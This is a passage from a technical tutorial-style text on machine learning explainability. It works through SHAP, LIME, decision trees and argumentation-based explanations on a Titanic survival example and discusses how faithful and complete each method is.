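(These figures use unrounded rates, so the last digit sometimes differs from what the rounded ones would give.)

The output of SHAP is the last row, together with the average of 0.384. The numbers add up to the prediction:

0.384 + 0.308 − 0.192 = 0.500.

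Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy and combine it with two others, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an absent feature gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, the feature's attribution must not fall. They prove that Shapley values give the only additive explanation with all three properties.

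The proof applies once we have chosen v, but there is more than one reasonable choice. Most classifiers cannot take an input with missing values, so we have to decide what "knowing only her sex" means.

### Two ways to treat an unknown feature

In the calculation above, v(female) was the model's average output for the women on the ship. This is the conditional version of v, which averages the model's output f over the passengers who share the known values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

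The interventional version keeps the known values and fills in the others from the whole passenger list, whether or not they normally go together. To calculate v(female), we give a woman the ticket of each passenger in turn, including the men. On the ship, 46% of the women travelled third class, but 55% of all passengers did. The expected output for a woman therefore falls from 0.742 to

0.242 × 0.968 + 0.207 × 0.921 + 0.551 × 0.500 = 0.700.

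Similarly, v(third class) rises from 0.242 to 0.264 because women now make up 35% of the average instead of 29%. The Shapley values become +0.276 for sex and −0.160 for ticket class.

| Version | Average | Female | Third class | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.384 | +0.308 | −0.192 | 0.500 |
| Interventional | 0.384 | +0.276 | −0.160 | 0.500 |

The two versions differ because sex and ticket class are related. In the conditional version, learning that a passenger is a woman also makes a better ticket more likely, so the positive value for sex includes some of the ticket's effect. Learning that a passenger travelled third class makes it more likely that the passenger is a man, so the negative value for ticket class includes some of the effect of sex. The interventional version ignores this relationship, which moves both values towards zero. They move by the same amount, 0.032,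 because they must add up to the same total.

A larger difference appears when the classifier ignores a feature. With the earlier classifier that uses only sex, the interventional value of our third-class woman's ticket is exactly 0. The conditional value is −0.03, even though changing her ticket could not affect the output.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show the same effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. The conditional values gave body mass index some importance even though it was not an input, because it is correlated with features the model used.

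They then compared interventional and conditional Shapley values on two tasks. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their averages across all applicants. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. In the second, they simulated a response to a cancer drug that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of those genes.

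Chen and colleagues conclude that interventional values are true to the model and conditional values are true to the data. This favours the interventional version for explaining a classifier, although it can involve running the classifier on feature combinations that never occur, such as a very young child with several children of her own.

The name "SHAP" can refer to either the conditional or the interventional version. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by conditional expectations, but they often assume independent features when estimating them, which in practice gives the interventional version. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two choices of the value function v agree only when the features are independent. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such assumptions alongside results.

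The number of sets S doubles with each added feature. Seven features give 128 sets, and 30 give more than a billion, so programs usually estimate Shapley values from a sample of the sets. One such method, Kernel SHAP, is closely related to LIME.

### Fitting a simple model with LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the five-step procedure for LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations).

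1. Make many altered copies of the record.
2. Run the classifier on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more it resembles the original record.
4. Choose a small number of features, so that the result stays readable.
5. Fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs, using the weights.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. More exactly, LIME looks for a simple model g that minimises

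Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over the copies z, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The weight of a copy is π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original record and σ is the width of the neighbourhood.

According to its documentation, the LIME package handles a categorical feature in a table by drawing values at the rate at which they occur in the training data, then recording only whether each one matches the original record. By default, it makes 5,000 copies and sets the kernel width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. It also divides numerical features into quartiles by default, but the user can, among other options, have it choose the ranges by entropy. The argumentation methods do this too, so using that option would make the comparison fairer.

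For the third-class woman and our toy model, there are four kinds of copy. The default width is about 1.06.

| Copy | Share of copies | Weight | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, third class | 19% | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| Woman, other class | 16% | 0.41 | 0.946 |
| Man, third class | 36% | 0.41 | 0.135 |
| Man, other class | 29% | 0.17 | 0.272 |

The best linear fit is

output ≈ 0.40 + 0.44 × (female) − 0.31 × (third class).

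(We leave out the package's slight shrinking of the coefficients, which hardly matters with 5,000 copies.)

For the woman herself, the linear model gives 0.53 instead of 0.50. The error arises because a third-class ticket lowers the output much more for women than for men, but a linear model without interactions has to use one coefficient for both. It still fits well overall, accounting for about 92% of the weighted variation in the outputs.

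Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may not be faithful if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the record. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. A user who saw only the 92% would not know that the fit is off by three points for this passenger.

The coefficients also depend on the width.

| Width σ | Female | Third class |
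|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.37 | −0.44 |
| 1.06 (default) | +0.44 | −0.31 |
| 3 | +0.50 | −0.25 |

With the narrow width, her ticket matters more than her sex, and with the other two it matters less. Both rankings are correct for their neighbourhoods. Changing only her sex lowers the output by 0.36, while changing only her ticket to a better one raises it by 0.45 on average. A wider neighbourhood gives more influence to men, for whom the ticket makes less difference. So there is no single answer to which feature mattered more for this passenger, even though we know the model completely.

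Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's procedure can produce Shapley values if we choose the weights differently. For a copy that keeps k of the M original feature values, the weight has to be

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)],

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. The weight is infinite for k = 0 and k = M, which forces the fitted model to match both the average output and the actual prediction. This is Kernel SHAP. LIME's usual weights do not impose this condition, so its fitted value can be 0.53 when the classifier's output is 0.50.

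LIME can still reveal what a classifier relies on, which a graph of the data cannot. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test messages correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A graph built from correlations would probably have linked "Posting" to atheism too, but it would not have shown that the classifier used the word.

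### Growing and pruning a tree

A decision tree algorithm repeats the entropy calculation that the argumentation methods use to choose their ranges. According to scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the algorithm finds the best cut across all the features, then repeats the search on each side of that cut.

In the passenger file, separating women from men lowers the entropy from 0.961 to 0.743, an information gain of 0.218. The best split on ticket class gains 0.076, so the tree tests sex first. The best next split separates third class from the other two among women, and first class from the other two among men.

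| Path | Passengers | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Female, first or second class | 170 | 95% |
| Female, third class | 144 | 50% |
| Male, first class | 122 | 37% |
| Male, second or third class | 455 | 14% |

The explanation for our passenger is the path "female, third class: 50%". One more split on each side would separate all six groups and reproduce the toy model exactly.

With all seven features, a tree can grow until many of its end points, called leaves, contain only a few passengers. Cost-complexity pruning cuts it back by minimising

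R_α(T) = R(T) + α × (number of leaves),

where R(T) measures the tree's error and α is the price of an extra leaf. For each branch, the algorithm calculates how much error the branch removes per extra leaf. It cuts off the branch with the lowest figure, and repeats this until every remaining branch is worth more than α.

R(T) is traditionally the share of cases the tree misclassifies, but scikit-learn uses the average impurity of the leaves, measured for example by entropy. For our passenger, this choice determines whether her ticket appears in the explanation.

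Suppose we count wrong predictions. Without the cut on ticket class, the tree predicts "survived" for all 314 women and is wrong about the 81 who died. With the cut, it is still wrong about 81 women: 9 in first or second class and 72 in third, whichever outcome it predicts for third class. The cut removes no errors, so any α above zero prunes it, and the path becomes "female: 74%".

With entropy, the same split lowers R(T) by 0.072, so pruning keeps it for any α below that. Pruning produces the four-leaf tree in the table for any α between about 0.002 and 0.023.

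The two pruned trees make the same number of wrong predictions, but "74%" poorly describes a group in which half the passengers died. The path still faithfully shows how the pruned tree reached its output. If the tree is a stand-in for another classifier, the path describes only the tree, and we need to check separately how well the tree agrees with that classifier.

### The outputs side by side

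Here is what each method gives for the third-class woman.

| Method | Output |
|---|---|
| SHAP, conditional | 0.384 + 0.308 (female) − 0.192 (third class) = 0.500 |
| SHAP, interventional | 0.384 + 0.276 (female) − 0.160 (third class) = 0.500 |
| LIME, default width | +0.44 (female), −0.31 (third class) |
| Decision tree, four leaves | Female, third class: 50% |
| Argument graph | No extension that fits her; "female" supports "survived" and "third class" attacks it |

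Of the methods compared here, only SHAP and LIME quantify each feature's effect on the prediction. This would help even with the first-class woman, whose prediction the argument graph explained well. The interventional Shapley values are +0.35 for her sex and +0.23 for her ticket, so her sex contributed about one and a half times as much as her ticket to the output of 0.97.

The tree path gives a size only for the result, but we can find the size of each step by following the average along the path, from 0.384 to 0.742 and then to 0.500. The changes, +0.358 and −0.242, are the "sex first" row of our Shapley table. A tree that split on the ticket first would give the other row. The conditional Shapley values therefore average each feature's change over the two trees, while a single tree uses only one order, which the reader may not notice.

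A path in the decision tree also doesn't show whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction. Readers of "female, third class: 50%" have to look at other branches to learn that being a woman raised the figure and the third-class ticket lowered it. The signs in SHAP and LIME show this immediately, as do the support and attack links in the argumentation graph.

Of the four methods, the tree shows interactions best. Travelling third class instead of first lowers the survival rate by 47 percentage points for women and 23 points for men. The four-leaf tree shows that the effect of ticket class depends on sex, because it splits the classes at a different place for women and men. SHAP takes the interaction into account but divides it between the two features, so the reader sees two numbers and no sign that they depend on each other. LIME's linear model leaves the interaction out. The argument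 graph has the same link from "third class" to "survived" for every passenger.

Argumentation's claimed strength is handling conflict. SHAP and LIME can show that two features pull in opposite directions, but not which features together form a coherent case, or which argument answers which objection. An extension is meant to show both. But no extension fits the third-class woman, so a plain list of features with a plus and a minus is more useful to her.

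People also want to know what would have changed the output, and the SHAP and LIME values are easy to misread as the answer. A first-class ticket would have raised her output by 0.468, to 0.968, but the Shapley value for her ticket is only −0.160. It is small because it compares her with the average passenger, and more than half of the passengers also travelled third class. LIME's 0.31 is closer but still too low. With the tree, we can move to the neighbouring branch and read off 95%. The graph's extension for first-class women shows that a different ticket would change the output, but not by how much.

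### The published comparisons

Both data-built methods come with comparisons of this kind. Bistarelli and colleagues compare Arg-XAI with a decision tree and with LIME.

The comparison with the decision tree tests whether the class at the end of a path also belongs to a semi-stable extension. In a tree trained on the Titanic data, the values in the extension for survival lead through "female" and "first class" to a test on the fare. The tree predicts "survived" whatever the fare is, which matches the extension.

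The LIME example is a 24-year-old woman in first class who boarded at Cherbourg, paid a fare of 100, and had one sibling or spouse and one parent or child aboard. LIME ranks her sex and ticket class highest, and both values are in the extension. The paper does not name the classifier LIME was explaining.

An earlier presentation of Arg-XAI contained two more comparisons that the 2023 paper leaves out. One used the heart data and RIPPER, an algorithm that learns a list of if-then rules. The other was a second LIME example, whose explanation names feature values that the record does not have. LIME's columns for categorical features indicate whether a copy matches the original, so we would expect the explanation to list the record's own values. Perhaps the explanation belongs to a different record, but either way the example cannot count as agreement.

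Salgado and colleagues announce a comparison with SHAP, LIME and pruned decision trees, but report results only for SHAP and the trees.

| Dataset | Highest-ranked by SHAP | First tests in the pruned tree |
|---|---|---|
| Titanic | sex, ticket class, age | sex, then ticket class and age (at about 6.5) |
| Diabetes | glucose, BMI, pregnancies, age | glucose (at about 127.5), then age (28.5) and BMI (29.95) |

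They write that these are the features their extensions retain most consistently, and that the agreement confirms their method captures the main patterns in the data.

SHAP needs a classifier, but the paper does not name the one behind its SHAP plots or state whether the values are conditional or interventional. The trees are trained on the datasets, so they predict what happened to the passengers and patients, not what that classifier would output. The SHAP plots also summarize the whole dataset, so they can show that sex mattered a lot overall but cannot confirm an explanation of one prediction.

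### Why agreement on the top features is weak evidence

The comparisons rule out some gross errors. If an extension had combined "male" with "survived", comparing it with the trees and the SHAP plots would have revealed the error. But most of the agreement between the methods was close to guaranteed.

Each of Salgado and colleagues' extensions contains a value for every feature, seven for Titanic and eight for diabetes, so the extensions would have included SHAP's highest-ranked features whichever they were. Age does not stand out in the Titanic extensions either, since both contain the same age range.

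A fairer test would use the features that Salgado and colleagues mention when they describe the extensions in words. For the Titanic data, these are sex, ticket class and fare. SHAP's top three are sex, ticket class and age, so two of the three match. Three features picked at random from the seven would include at least two of SHAP's top three 37% of the time.

The LIME comparison in Arg-XAI has the same problem. The extension contains a value for each of the seven features, and the chosen passenger matches all of them except age. The passenger's values for LIME's two highest-ranked features were therefore bound to be in the extension unless one of those features was age. The tree comparison could have failed but was unlikely to, because 91 of the 94 women in first class survived and almost any tree trained on this data would predict survival for them.

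Some of the matching cut points are also less impressive than they look. The diabetes tree and the argument graph both divide glucose at 127.5, probably because both cuts come from the same calculation on the same data. The graph's ranges are set by choosing the cut with the highest information gain, and a tree that uses entropy chooses its first test the same way. Further down, where the tree works with only some of the patients, it divides BMI at 29.95, while the graph divides it at 27.85.

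The underlying reason for the agreement is that all these methods started from the same strong associations. Ranking the features by their correlation with survival would also put sex first. If that ranking agreed with SHAP as closely as the extensions did, the agreement would not be evidence for causal discovery or argumentation. Neither paper includes such a baseline.

The agreement could easily disappear. The two earlier classifiers, one using only sex and the other only first-class travel, illustrate this for the first-class woman.

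| Classifier | SHAP value of "female" | SHAP value of "first class" | Argument graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only sex | +0.65 | 0 | both support "survived" |
| Uses only ticket class | 0 | +0.76 | both support "survived" |

The (interventional) SHAP values change completely, while the graph stays the same. The published comparisons do not include a classifier like either of these.

SHAP is also an imperfect standard. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. The methods often agreed broadly but ordered the features differently. Agreement with one SHAP plot on a few top features is therefore a weak test, and a plot from another method might have given a different result.

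Neither paper defines a score for agreement or states in advance what result would count as a failure. A stricter comparison would specify the classifier and the version of SHAP, choose the records before computing any explanations, and count how often the methods give a feature the same direction. It would also need to include difficult records and a rule, set in advance, for scoring them. For the 144 women in third class, for example, SHAP gives two values with opposite signs, while our graph has no extension that fits.

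## Testing whether the explanation is faithful to the classifier

Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still disagree about many people. For example, a classifier we can call sex-and-ticket outputs "survived" only for women in first or second class. By the counts from AnalyticsDojo, it and our sex-only classifier are each right for 701 of the 891 passengers. They disagree about all 144 women in third class, but half of these women survived, so each classifier is right about 72 of them.

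A framework built from the data explains both classifiers with the same graph. Bistarelli and colleagues consider it an advantage that Arg-XAI works with any classifier in this way.

The advantage is smaller than it sounds, because SHAP and LIME also work with any classifier and need only its outputs. Arg-XAI doesn't need to run the classifier at all, which helps people who have the data but no access to the model. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that someone can hide a biased model behind harmless-looking SHAP and LIME explanations. Arg-XAI's graph of the data can't be manipulated this way, but only because the graph looks the same whether or not the model is biased.

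Matching the classifier is the wrong goal for people who want to understand the data rather than the classifier. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple stand-in models to neural networks that predict numbers. Some stand-ins closely matched their networks but predicted the real values less accurately than linear models trained directly on the data.

Salgado and colleagues plan to add fidelity measures, tests of whether explanations change appropriately when features change, and tests on data that differ from the original. We can already run simple versions of the first two on our example.

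### Rebuilding the graph from the classifier's outputs

The easiest test is to replace the survival column with the classifier's outputs, rebuild the graph with the same settings, and compare the two. If a link disappears or changes sign, the original graph described the passengers rather than the classifier.

Here are the correlations of three feature arguments with "survived", first for the real outcomes and then for the outputs of the two classifiers.

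| | Real outcomes | Sex-only | Sex-and-ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.54 | +1.00 | +0.66 |
| First class | +0.29 | +0.10 | +0.35 |
| Third class | −0.32 | −0.14 | −0.54 |

At our cut-off of 0.17, the graph for the sex-only classifier correctly has no links between ticket class and the outcome. It also has an extension that fits the third-class woman, {female, third class, survived}, because "third class" no longer attacks "survived".

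However, this result depends on the cut-off. At the 0.05 that Salgado and colleagues use, both ticket links would return, because women were over-represented in first class and under-represented in third. Causal discovery could remove the links in principle, but Fisher's test would fail here because the classifier's output is an exact copy of the "female" column, so the test cannot invert the covariance matrix.

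A related test is to swap in a classifier that disagrees with the original and check whether the explanation changes. We can tell without any calculation that a graph built from the data fails, because it stays the same when the classifier changes. The rebuilt graphs pass for the two classifiers in the table, since only one graph has ticket links.

The graphs fail to distinguish a harder pair of classifiers, because one link per feature cannot show whether features are combined with "and" or "or". Suppose a sex-or-ticket classifier outputs "survived" for all women and for everyone in first class. Its output differs from the sex-and-ticket classifier's for 144 women in third class and 122 men in first class, or 30% of all passengers. But its correlations are +0.75 for "female", +0.58 for "first class" and −0.43 for "third class", so its graph has the same links. Only the weights differ, and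 the semi-stable rule doesn't use them.

### Changing one feature at a time

Under the reinforcement condition, supporters should raise the probability of a class and attackers should lower it. We can test this separately for each link by changing one feature in a passenger's record and running the classifier again.

Every link in our graph passes for the toy model from the SHAP comparison.

- Changing a man to a woman raises the output by 0.60 in first class, 0.76 in second and 0.36 in third.
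- Changing any other ticket to first class raises it by between 0.05 and 0.47.
- Changing any other ticket to third class lowers it by between 0.02 and 0.47.

For the sex-only classifier, as we saw, the links from ticket class fail. Unlike the rebuilt graph, this test doesn't depend on a cut-off.

Potyka and colleagues note that the condition needs a more precise definition for categorical features. In the toy model, for example, a second-class ticket raises the output for a woman by 0.42 compared with third class but lowers it by 0.05 compared with first. Whether second class is a supporter or an attacker depends on the class it is compared with, so the explanation should name that class.

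We can also use the condition to build a graph rather than check one. In *Explaining Causal Models with Argumentation* (2022), Rago, Baroni and Toni draw only links that satisfy a version of reinforcement, so every link they show is correct. Potyka and colleagues argue that having only correct links is desirable but not enough.

### Correct but incomplete graphs

An explanation is correct if every effect it shows is real, and complete if it leaves out no real effects. Reinforcement checks only correctness. A graph with no links satisfies reinforcement because it shows no effects that could be false.

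Potyka and colleagues show that a more serious attempt can be just as uninformative. Their "naive" graph has one argument for each yes/no feature. It includes a link only if switching the feature on moves the class probability in the same direction for every combination of the other features. With ten features, this means comparing 512 pairs of inputs for each feature.

The XOR function outputs 1 if exactly one of two features, A and B, is true. Switching A on raises the output when B is false and lowers it when B is true, so A is neither a supporter nor an attacker. The same is true of B. The graph therefore has no links, although the output depends entirely on A and B. A correlation-based graph would also have no links if all four combinations were equally common, because neither feature would correlate with the output.

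XOR is an extreme case, but the sex-and-ticket classifier has a similar problem. If we treat its ticket feature as "third class or not", sex changes the output only for passengers outside third class, and the ticket changes it only for women. Neither feature always changes the output, so the naive graph is empty here too. A looser rule would include a link if the feature sometimes moves the output in the link's direction and never in the opposite direction. This would restore both links, but it wouldn't help with XOR.

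Potyka and colleagues give the example of a credit decision in which a university degree matters for low-income applicants but not for high-income ones. Similarly, a drug may help most patients but harm those with a certain condition.

Numerical features can cause trouble even alone. Suppose a classifier detects anomalies with the formula

C(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x²)),

where x is the distance of a measurement from its usual value, with a plus or minus sign. The output is 0.73 at x = −1, falls to 0.50 at x = 0 and rises to 0.73 again at x = 1. Increasing x lowers the output on one side of zero and raises it on the other, so a single link from x to "anomaly" cannot have the right sign everywhere.

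Health risks often behave like this, since both low and high blood pressure can be warning signs. The diabetes graph of Salgado and colleagues has only two ranges for blood pressure, below 69 and from 69 up, so it could not show a classifier responding to both extremes.

Potyka and colleagues suggest three remedies.

- A joint argument stands for several feature values at once. For example, "woman in first or second class" would describe the sex-and-ticket classifier exactly.
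- A joint link starts from two or more arguments and applies only when all of them hold.
- Separate arguments for different ranges of a numerical feature can each have their own link. For the anomaly classifier, one range would end at zero and the other would start there.

Choosing the ranges is difficult for a large neural network because we can't easily tell where its behaviour changes. Wide ranges can hide effects or give them the wrong sign, while narrow ones make the graph large. Choosing ranges is easier for ensembles of decision trees because we can read the cut points from the trees. For random forests, *Explaining Random Forests using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks (Technical Report)* (2022) proves that a suitable graph is correct and complete.

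Potyka and colleagues warn in their slides that the extra structure can make an explanation harder to understand. They conjecture that the naive graph can be correct and complete only if the classifier is strongly monotonic, meaning that each feature moves the output in one direction, whatever the values of the other features.

Our toy model meets this condition if we rank the tickets from third class to first, but the graph still shows only the direction of each effect, not its size.

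### Predicting with the extensions

If an explanation describes a classifier well, we should be able to use it to predict the classifier's outputs. Testing this requires measuring both coverage, which is the share of cases the explanation applies to, and agreement, which is the share of those cases in which its prediction matches the classifier's output.

The two extensions with an outcome in our example cover 441 of the 891 passengers (49%) and match the real outcome for 391 of these (89%). A decision tree with a single split on sex covers all 891 and matches the outcome for 701 (79%).

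The extensions have the higher percentage only because they leave out the passengers whose survival is harder to predict. For the 441 they cover, the tree makes the same predictions, so the extensions add nothing to the split on sex as a way to predict survival. Both are right for 391 of these passengers, and the tree is also right for 310 of the 450 that the extensions leave out.

For faithfulness, we need to compare the predictions with a classifier's outputs instead of the real outcomes. Here are the results for four classifiers.

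| Classifier | Outputs "survived" for | Right about survival | Extensions agree | Split on sex agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-only | all women | 701 | 441 of 441 | 891 of 891 |
| Sex-and-ticket | women in first or second class | 701 | 441 of 441 | 747 of 891 |
| Sex-or-ticket | all women, and men in first class | 669 | 441 of 441 | 769 of 891 |
| Ticket-only | everyone in first class | 605 | 441 of 441 | 549 of 891 |

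The extensions agree perfectly with all four classifiers because the classifiers disagree only about the other 450 passengers. Reporting "100% agreement" without the coverage would make the explanation look excellent, although it does not distinguish between these classifiers. The split on sex agrees less well with three of the four, but its score shows which classifiers it describes badly.

A single percentage can also mislead when one output is much more common than the other. Predicting "died" for everyone would match the sex-and-ticket classifier for 721 passengers (81%) but miss all 170 that the classifier labels "survived". *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes calculating fidelity separately for each class, which would reveal these misses.

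### Shapley values for features that make no difference

SHAP runs the classifier, so it passes the swap test that graphs built from data fail. But a Shapley value can still incorrectly indicate whether a feature matters. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) demonstrate this in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* with a model that has two yes/no features.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
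|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the output stays at 1 as long as feature 1 does, whatever the value of feature 2. Only feature 1 matters for this row's output, yet its Shapley value is 0 and feature 2's is 0.25.

To see why, we can follow the expected output as we reveal the features. It is 0.75 if we know neither, 1 if we know only feature 1, and 1.25 if we know only feature 2. Revealing feature 1 first raises the expectation by 0.25, but revealing it second lowers it by 0.25, so the average is 0. Revealing feature 2 first raises the expectation by 0.5, and revealing it second changes nothing, so the average is 0.25. Choosing between conditional and interventional values doesn't help, because they are the same when the features are independent, as they are here.

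The sex-and-ticket classifier gives a similar result for a woman in third class. It outputs "died" for everyone in third class, so her sex makes no difference, but the interventional Shapley value for her sex is +0.13. The value for her ticket is −0.32, and the average output is 0.19. The support link from "female" to "survived" in our graph is misleading in the same way.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what we want to know. The +0.13 correctly reflects that being a woman raises this classifier's output on average when we don't know the ticket. But many readers will take it to mean that her sex affected her own output, which is false.

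Létoffé and colleagues want scores that answer this second question. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the output. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some sufficient set from which we cannot remove anything. They then keep the Shapley formula but replace the expected output with

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient, and 0 otherwise.

With this change, feature 1 gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0. For our third-class woman, the ticket gets 1 and her sex gets 0. In general, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. *The Explanation Game* (2025) also attributes the problem to the usual choice of v rather than to Shapley values themselves. But the new scores are never negative, so they don't show which features counted against the output.

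Létoffé and colleagues also compared the feature rankings from their tool, nuSHAP, with those from the SHAP tool on 11 datasets. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top few features. The mean overlap was below 0.5 on eight datasets and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits, but 0.84 on the small iris dataset.

They summarise this as essentially no correlation, which seems too strong for iris. They also use their own definition of relevance as the standard for the comparison. For complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so its guarantee doesn't extend to inputs outside the sample. Still, the results suggest that contradictions between SHAP and this definition also occur outside invented examples.

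SHAP values also depend on how people prepare the features. Patel trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, then rounded each person's age to the middle of a range before passing it to the forest. This changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of the 120 people tested. But for between 46% and 100% of them, depending on the ranges, the SHAP value for age changed by more than random variation would explain.

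Patel points out that this is not necessarily an error in SHAP, because the forest did receive a different input. But it does mean SHAP, like LIME, should use the same ranges as the argument graph when we compare them.

### LIME's fit and its changing results

*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) sorts the known problems with LIME into three kinds. The altered copies may not be close enough to the record, the simple model may not match the classifier, and the explanation may change from one run to the next.

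The last problem arises because LIME makes its copies at random. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that fixing the random seed avoids this, but a fixed seed only repeats one of the possible explanations. Patel measured the variation by explaining the same predictions several times, with 5,000 copies per explanation. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for Kernel SHAP, and the top three features were typically the same.

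A stable explanation can still describe the classifier poorly, and fit was a larger problem here. In Patel's main experiment, LIME's linear model typically accounted for only 55% of the weighted variation in the forest's outputs, compared with 92% in our toy example. Turning on LIME's default ranges for numerical features raised the 55% to 62%.

As in our toy example, a good average fit can hide errors close to the record we want to explain. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a neural network on simulated points and fitted simple models around each of 50 inputs near its decision boundary. The mean squared difference between the simple models' probabilities and the network's was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the input. Only about 4% of the test points were that close, so they had little influence on the average.

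Burger also tested LIME on census data. LIME draws each feature of its copies separately, which can produce unusual combinations. A detector for such combinations flagged 36% of the copies, compared with 10% of real people. Burger then replaced the copies with resampled records of similar real people. This changed the top-ranked feature in 90% of 250 explanations and brought LIME's simple model closer to the classifier. Drawing a second sample from the same real records changed the top feature in only 8%.

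Burger cautions that the two ways of making copies differ in several respects, so we cannot attribute the result to the unusual combinations alone. Shuffling the columns of the resampled records changed the top feature in 16% to 20% of cases, but the simple models still matched the classifier's predictions about as well as before. Two explanations can therefore do equally well on a prediction test and still give different main reasons. This is also true of argument graphs, so a test of agreement cannot replace the reinforcement test.

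*Regional Explanations* (2026) finds that LIME and local Shapley values also have difficulty identifying which features matter within a region when a classifier follows different rules in different regions.

### Decision trees as stand-ins

To use a tree as a stand-in for the classifier, we need to train the tree on the classifier's outputs instead of the true labels. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that existing methods for finding the best small tree can do this with no other change.

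A stand-in tree can match the classifier better in some leaves than in others. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for reasoning about decision trees, defines a leaf's fidelity as the estimated probability that the classifier gives the same output as the leaf. A one-split tree trained on the outputs of the sex-and-ticket classifier splits on sex. Its overall fidelity is 84%, but fidelity differs greatly between its two leaves.

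| Leaf | Tree's output | Classifier agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Male | died | 577 of 577 (100%) |
| Female | survived | 170 of 314 (54%) |

A woman in third class should therefore see the 54%, not the 84%. Adding one more split, between third class and the other two, gives a three-leaf tree that matches the classifier exactly. An argument graph could similarly show its reliability by reporting the agreement for each extension separately.

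Real classifiers are rarely this simple. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measured how well different surrogate models matched neural networks near a given input. Linear models and ordinary decision trees fit sharply worse as the networks became more complex, and linear models declined the most. An ordinary tree divides the inputs with straight cuts on one feature at a time, so it needs many cuts to follow a curved boundary.

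The survey describes a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer showing that any random forest or boosted ensemble can be converted into a single decision tree of minimal size that gives the same output for every input. Even that tree may be too large to read. Deciding whether a given tree is equivalent to an ensemble is NP-hard, so for a large ensemble it is usually more practical to estimate fidelity on a sample of inputs.

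## Building the framework from the classifier itself

The graph of the passenger data failed the swap test because it was built without using the classifier. A framework built from the classifier takes its links from the classifier's structure or outputs, so it can change when the classifier does. Some methods translate each part of the classifier into an argument, and others build a separate, simpler graph that approximates the classifier.

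### Translating a random forest

A random forest is a set of decision trees that vote on the class. *Explaining Random Forests using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) represents a forest as a BAF with three layers.

- The bottom layer contains the feature arguments. A numerical feature gets one argument for each range between the cut points that appear in the trees.
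- The middle layer contains a rule argument for each leaf of each tree. The path to the leaf gives the rule's conditions, and the leaf gives its class.
- The top layer contains the class arguments.

Different values of a feature attack each other, as before. A feature argument also attacks every rule whose conditions it contradicts. Each rule supports the class it votes for and attacks every other class. The forest determines all these links, so nobody has to choose bins or a cut-off.

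For example, three small trees can form the sex-and-ticket classifier, which outputs "survived" only for women in first or second class.

| Tree | Rules |
|---|---|
| 1 | Female → survived; male → died |
| 2 | First or second class → survived; third class → died |
| 3 | Female in first or second class → survived; female in third class → died; male → died |

The graph for this forest has 14 arguments (five feature values, seven rules and two classes), 26 attacks and 7 supports. The graph is large for a classifier we can describe in one sentence, but every link accurately reflects the classifier.

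Potyka and colleagues use bi-stable labellings, which settle conflicts by majority, because the usual semantics would not suit this graph. If we used only the attacks, one tree voting against a class would be enough to reject it, and many passengers would again have no outcome. In a bi-stable labelling, every argument must be *in* or *out*, under two conditions.

- An argument is *in* exactly when all its attackers are *out* or it has more accepted supporters than accepted attackers.
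- An argument is *out* exactly when it has more accepted attackers than accepted supporters.

For the third-class woman, "female" and "third class" are *in*. They attack every rule that does not apply to her, which leaves one accepted rule per tree. Tree 1 votes for "survived", and trees 2 and 3 vote for "died". "Died" has two accepted supporters and one accepted attacker, so it is *in* and "survived" is *out*.

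This gives us an accepted set that fits her, which the data-built graph could not provide. The set includes the rule "female → survived", so it also shows the evidence against the output. But that rule attacks "died", so the set is not conflict-free. We get an explanation for every passenger, but we lose the guarantee of internal coherence that an extension provides.

### What the proofs guarantee

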